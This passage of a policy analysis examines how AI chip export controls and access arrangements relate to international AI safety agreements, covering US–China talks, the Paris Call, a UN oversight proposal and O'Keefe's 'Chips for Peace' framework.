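| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in the published summaries |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders wanted them, without defining them | Not in the published summaries |
| Military use | A human involved in any major operation | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
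| AI chips | H200 remains the best chip China can buy | Not in the published summaries |

The published record does not suggest that the United States traded access to chips for these agreements. It had allowed H200 sales nine months before the two sides agreed on the channel, and its new rule on remote access left China worse off just before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A private exchange is still possible, because the Commerce Department could quietly approve licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies. But the safety promises required so little of China that it had little reason to demand anything in return.

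### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Other governments have tried to agree on AI safety without the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign either.

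Signatories gained no known right to chips or models. The American companies partly make up for their government's absence, since they can submit models for testing and report incidents without its signature. But Anthropic had withheld a model from British testers in September, reportedly at the White House's request, and companies could set aside a voluntary promise made in Paris just as easily.

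On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can include every state, but it has no chips to grant or withhold. Independent inspectors would also need to see the models and data centres, and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen four days earlier suggest he would refuse inspections.

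### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed using chips to obtain the kind of commitments that the Paris Call lacks. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, describes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would make three commitments:

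- to regulate frontier AI at home
- to share its benefits, especially with poorer members
- to keep dangerous systems away from states outside the agreement

If Kenya joined an international agreement on AI safety, it would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before anyone could use them in the country. Its regulators would find those developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, and almost no one else. If a model had dangerous capabilities, the rules would set out whether and how the developer could release it. The agreement would not cover other models.

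In return, Kenya could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training for its experts, or cash. An international organisation would write the safety standards, and Kenya would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check that Kenya had done so. If Kenya broke the rules, it could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

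The parts depend on one another. The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls prevent a state from attracting AI companies by staying outside and regulating less.

O'Keefe modeled his proposal on nuclear diplomacy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy under international supervision. Even with strong American support, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not begin work until 1957, almost four years later, so the single year that Guterres allows is very short. O'Keefe also draws on COCOM, through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. He said on a Lawfare podcast that the proposal was largely a collection of ideas others had already discussed.

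Atoms for Peace also spread the means to build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. O'Keefe sees the same danger in AI, because a state could take chips or model weights as its share of the benefits, then leave the agreement and keep them. Remote access to computing power and models is safer for the agreement because the supplier can cut it off. But since the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, foreign governments have had good reason not to depend on such access, so a cautious member would value it least.

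### Objections to the proposal

O'Keefe acknowledges several of the problems. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so withholding them does more damage to ordinary businesses. Nuclear inspectors needed decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to verify, at a cost states would accept, what a data centre is computing. The agreement would also need steady funding, which arms control bodies have often lacked. It would work best if private companies did most frontier development, because governments may be lenient with national champions and even more so with their own military projects.

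O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join the agreement, but accepts that it would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry. That industry was still small in late 2026. But excluding a country from American technology already achieved less than he had assumed, because a state that refused to regulate AI could download Chinese models a few months behind the frontier.

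O'Keefe assumed that the United States would regulate its own frontier developers and then ask others to do the same. Events since 2024 have also undermined that assumption. American rules for frontier developers remain mostly voluntary, and the president opposes strict ones. The United States has asked for the opposite abroad. The 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which is linked to Pax Silica, committed to favouring growth over strict regulation. O'Keefe's approach could still work under a different president, but the United States would have to accept the same limits it asked of chip buyers.

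### Access as a reward for safety

Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department resembles O'Keefe's bargain more closely than any chip deal does. The company regained its market by promising safety work, and officials could reimpose the controls if it broke that promise. No foreign government has publicly made a comparable exchange.

Washington could have asked the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to promise to test any frontier model trained on American chips. Both accepted demanding terms on other subjects, and this promise would have been almost no burden while they had no such models. Such promises are easiest to obtain early, before a developer has a valuable model that a test might delay.

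China's safety commitments matter most after those of the United States, but chips would be a poor reward for them. Beijing has held back most of the H200s that its companies may buy, and Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders". Beijing might value Blackwell chips more, but those would help Chinese developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the benefit of testing them. Rented compute is a more promising reward because Washington can withdraw it. BIS could, for example, license a data centre abroad to serve a Chinese developer on condition that the developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. The November rule allows for such terms, but BIS has not announced any.

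### Controls as a source of mistrust

Chinese officials have long tied AI safety talks to export controls. When the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined a fair relationship as one without zero-sum competition, in which neither country seeks "unilateral absolute advantage". American chip policy aims at something close to that advantage. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about summit diplomacy, China Money Network reported.

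The controls did not prevent the agreements of 2026. China threatened countermeasures over the Commerce Department's remote-access rule, but Xi still met Trump three days after its release and called for cooperation on AI safety. Beijing apparently wants that cooperation for its own reasons, or at least the credit for proposing it.

Mistrust is likely to matter more once the two sides have to share information. A useful incident report might reveal where a model was running and how much compute its developer had. If a Chinese company had trained the model on smuggled chips, American investigators could use the report as evidence against it. American developers would worry about revealing a new hacking ability to a rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The governments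 could also promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, though American prosecutors would dislike that.

Supporters of the controls can argue that a secure American lead makes safety easier, because a developer that is well ahead can afford to delay a risky model. But President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent likewise called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Officials with such a lead may also decide that they do not need an international agreement.

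### Promises that may not last

A safety agreement usually requires a state to act first and receive its reward over several years, but American policy on access has often changed within weeks or months.

| American measure | Began | Reversed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025, when BIS announced it would not enforce the rule | 4 months |
| Block on H20 sales to China | 9 April 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | 3 months |
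| Blacklisting of subsidiaries | 29 September 2025 | 30 October 2025, suspended for a year | 31 days |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Request to keep new models from British testers | Reported 24 September 2026 | Reported 11 October 2026 | 17 days |

All five reversals loosened a restriction, so they give other governments a reason to doubt American threats. Southeast Asian governments have more reason to doubt American promises, because Malaysia agreed in October 2025 to align itself with American export controls and Singapore joined Pax Silica that December, yet both were on the list of countries needing licences by November 2026.

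Even moderate doubt greatly reduces what a promise is worth. Suppose Washington offers a country five yearly shipments of chips in return for strict AI regulation, and the policy has a four in five chance of surviving each year. The number of shipments the country can expect is:

0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.8<sup>4</sup> + 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.7

Washington would have to offer nearly twice as many chips to make an unreliable deal as attractive as a reliable one. It could instead make the policy harder to change by putting the terms in a treaty or having Congress approve them, much as Congress reviews nuclear cooperation agreements.

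Divisions among American officials add to the doubt about American promises. Bessent has publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played this down after Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne. China's promises are not much firmer. In November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral controls by only two months, so it could resume them in January. An incident channel suits two governments whose promises are this uncertain, because neither loses much if the other stops answering.

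### What counts as fair access

China presents fairness as equal treatment between states. Wang asked Washington to treat Chinese companies fairly, and Premier Li Qiang has warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries. This argument has wide support among governments. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. But China's own export licences for rare earths discriminate between buyers.

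Gulf governments have made a different case. Emirati officials pointed to India's better status under export rules and argued that a loyal partner and large investor deserved the same, rather than asking Washington to treat every country alike. On this view, access is fair if it reflects what a country contributes. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* similarly describes membership of Pax Silica, which Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other, as "equity" in a shared project. The approach rewards cooperation, but it favours countries that can promise a trillion dollars or host an air base.

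Poorer countries have little to offer in such a bargain, and none of the largest chip approvals has gone to one. They also have reason to distrust an AI agreement modelled on the nuclear bargain. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because five states may keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else gives up the right to them. An AI agreement would look similarly discriminatory if American companies kept building frontier models while other members accepted inspections. O'Keefe concedes that some developing countries feel the IAEA's benefit programmes have fallen short, and wants the countries receiving benefits to take the lead in defining those benefits.

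Many of these countries would lose little by accepting limits on training frontier models, since they have no prospect of training one soon. They would lose much more if a safety agreement restricted the open-weight models they already use. An African government that now runs a free Chinese model would have no reason to give it up without an affordable replacement.
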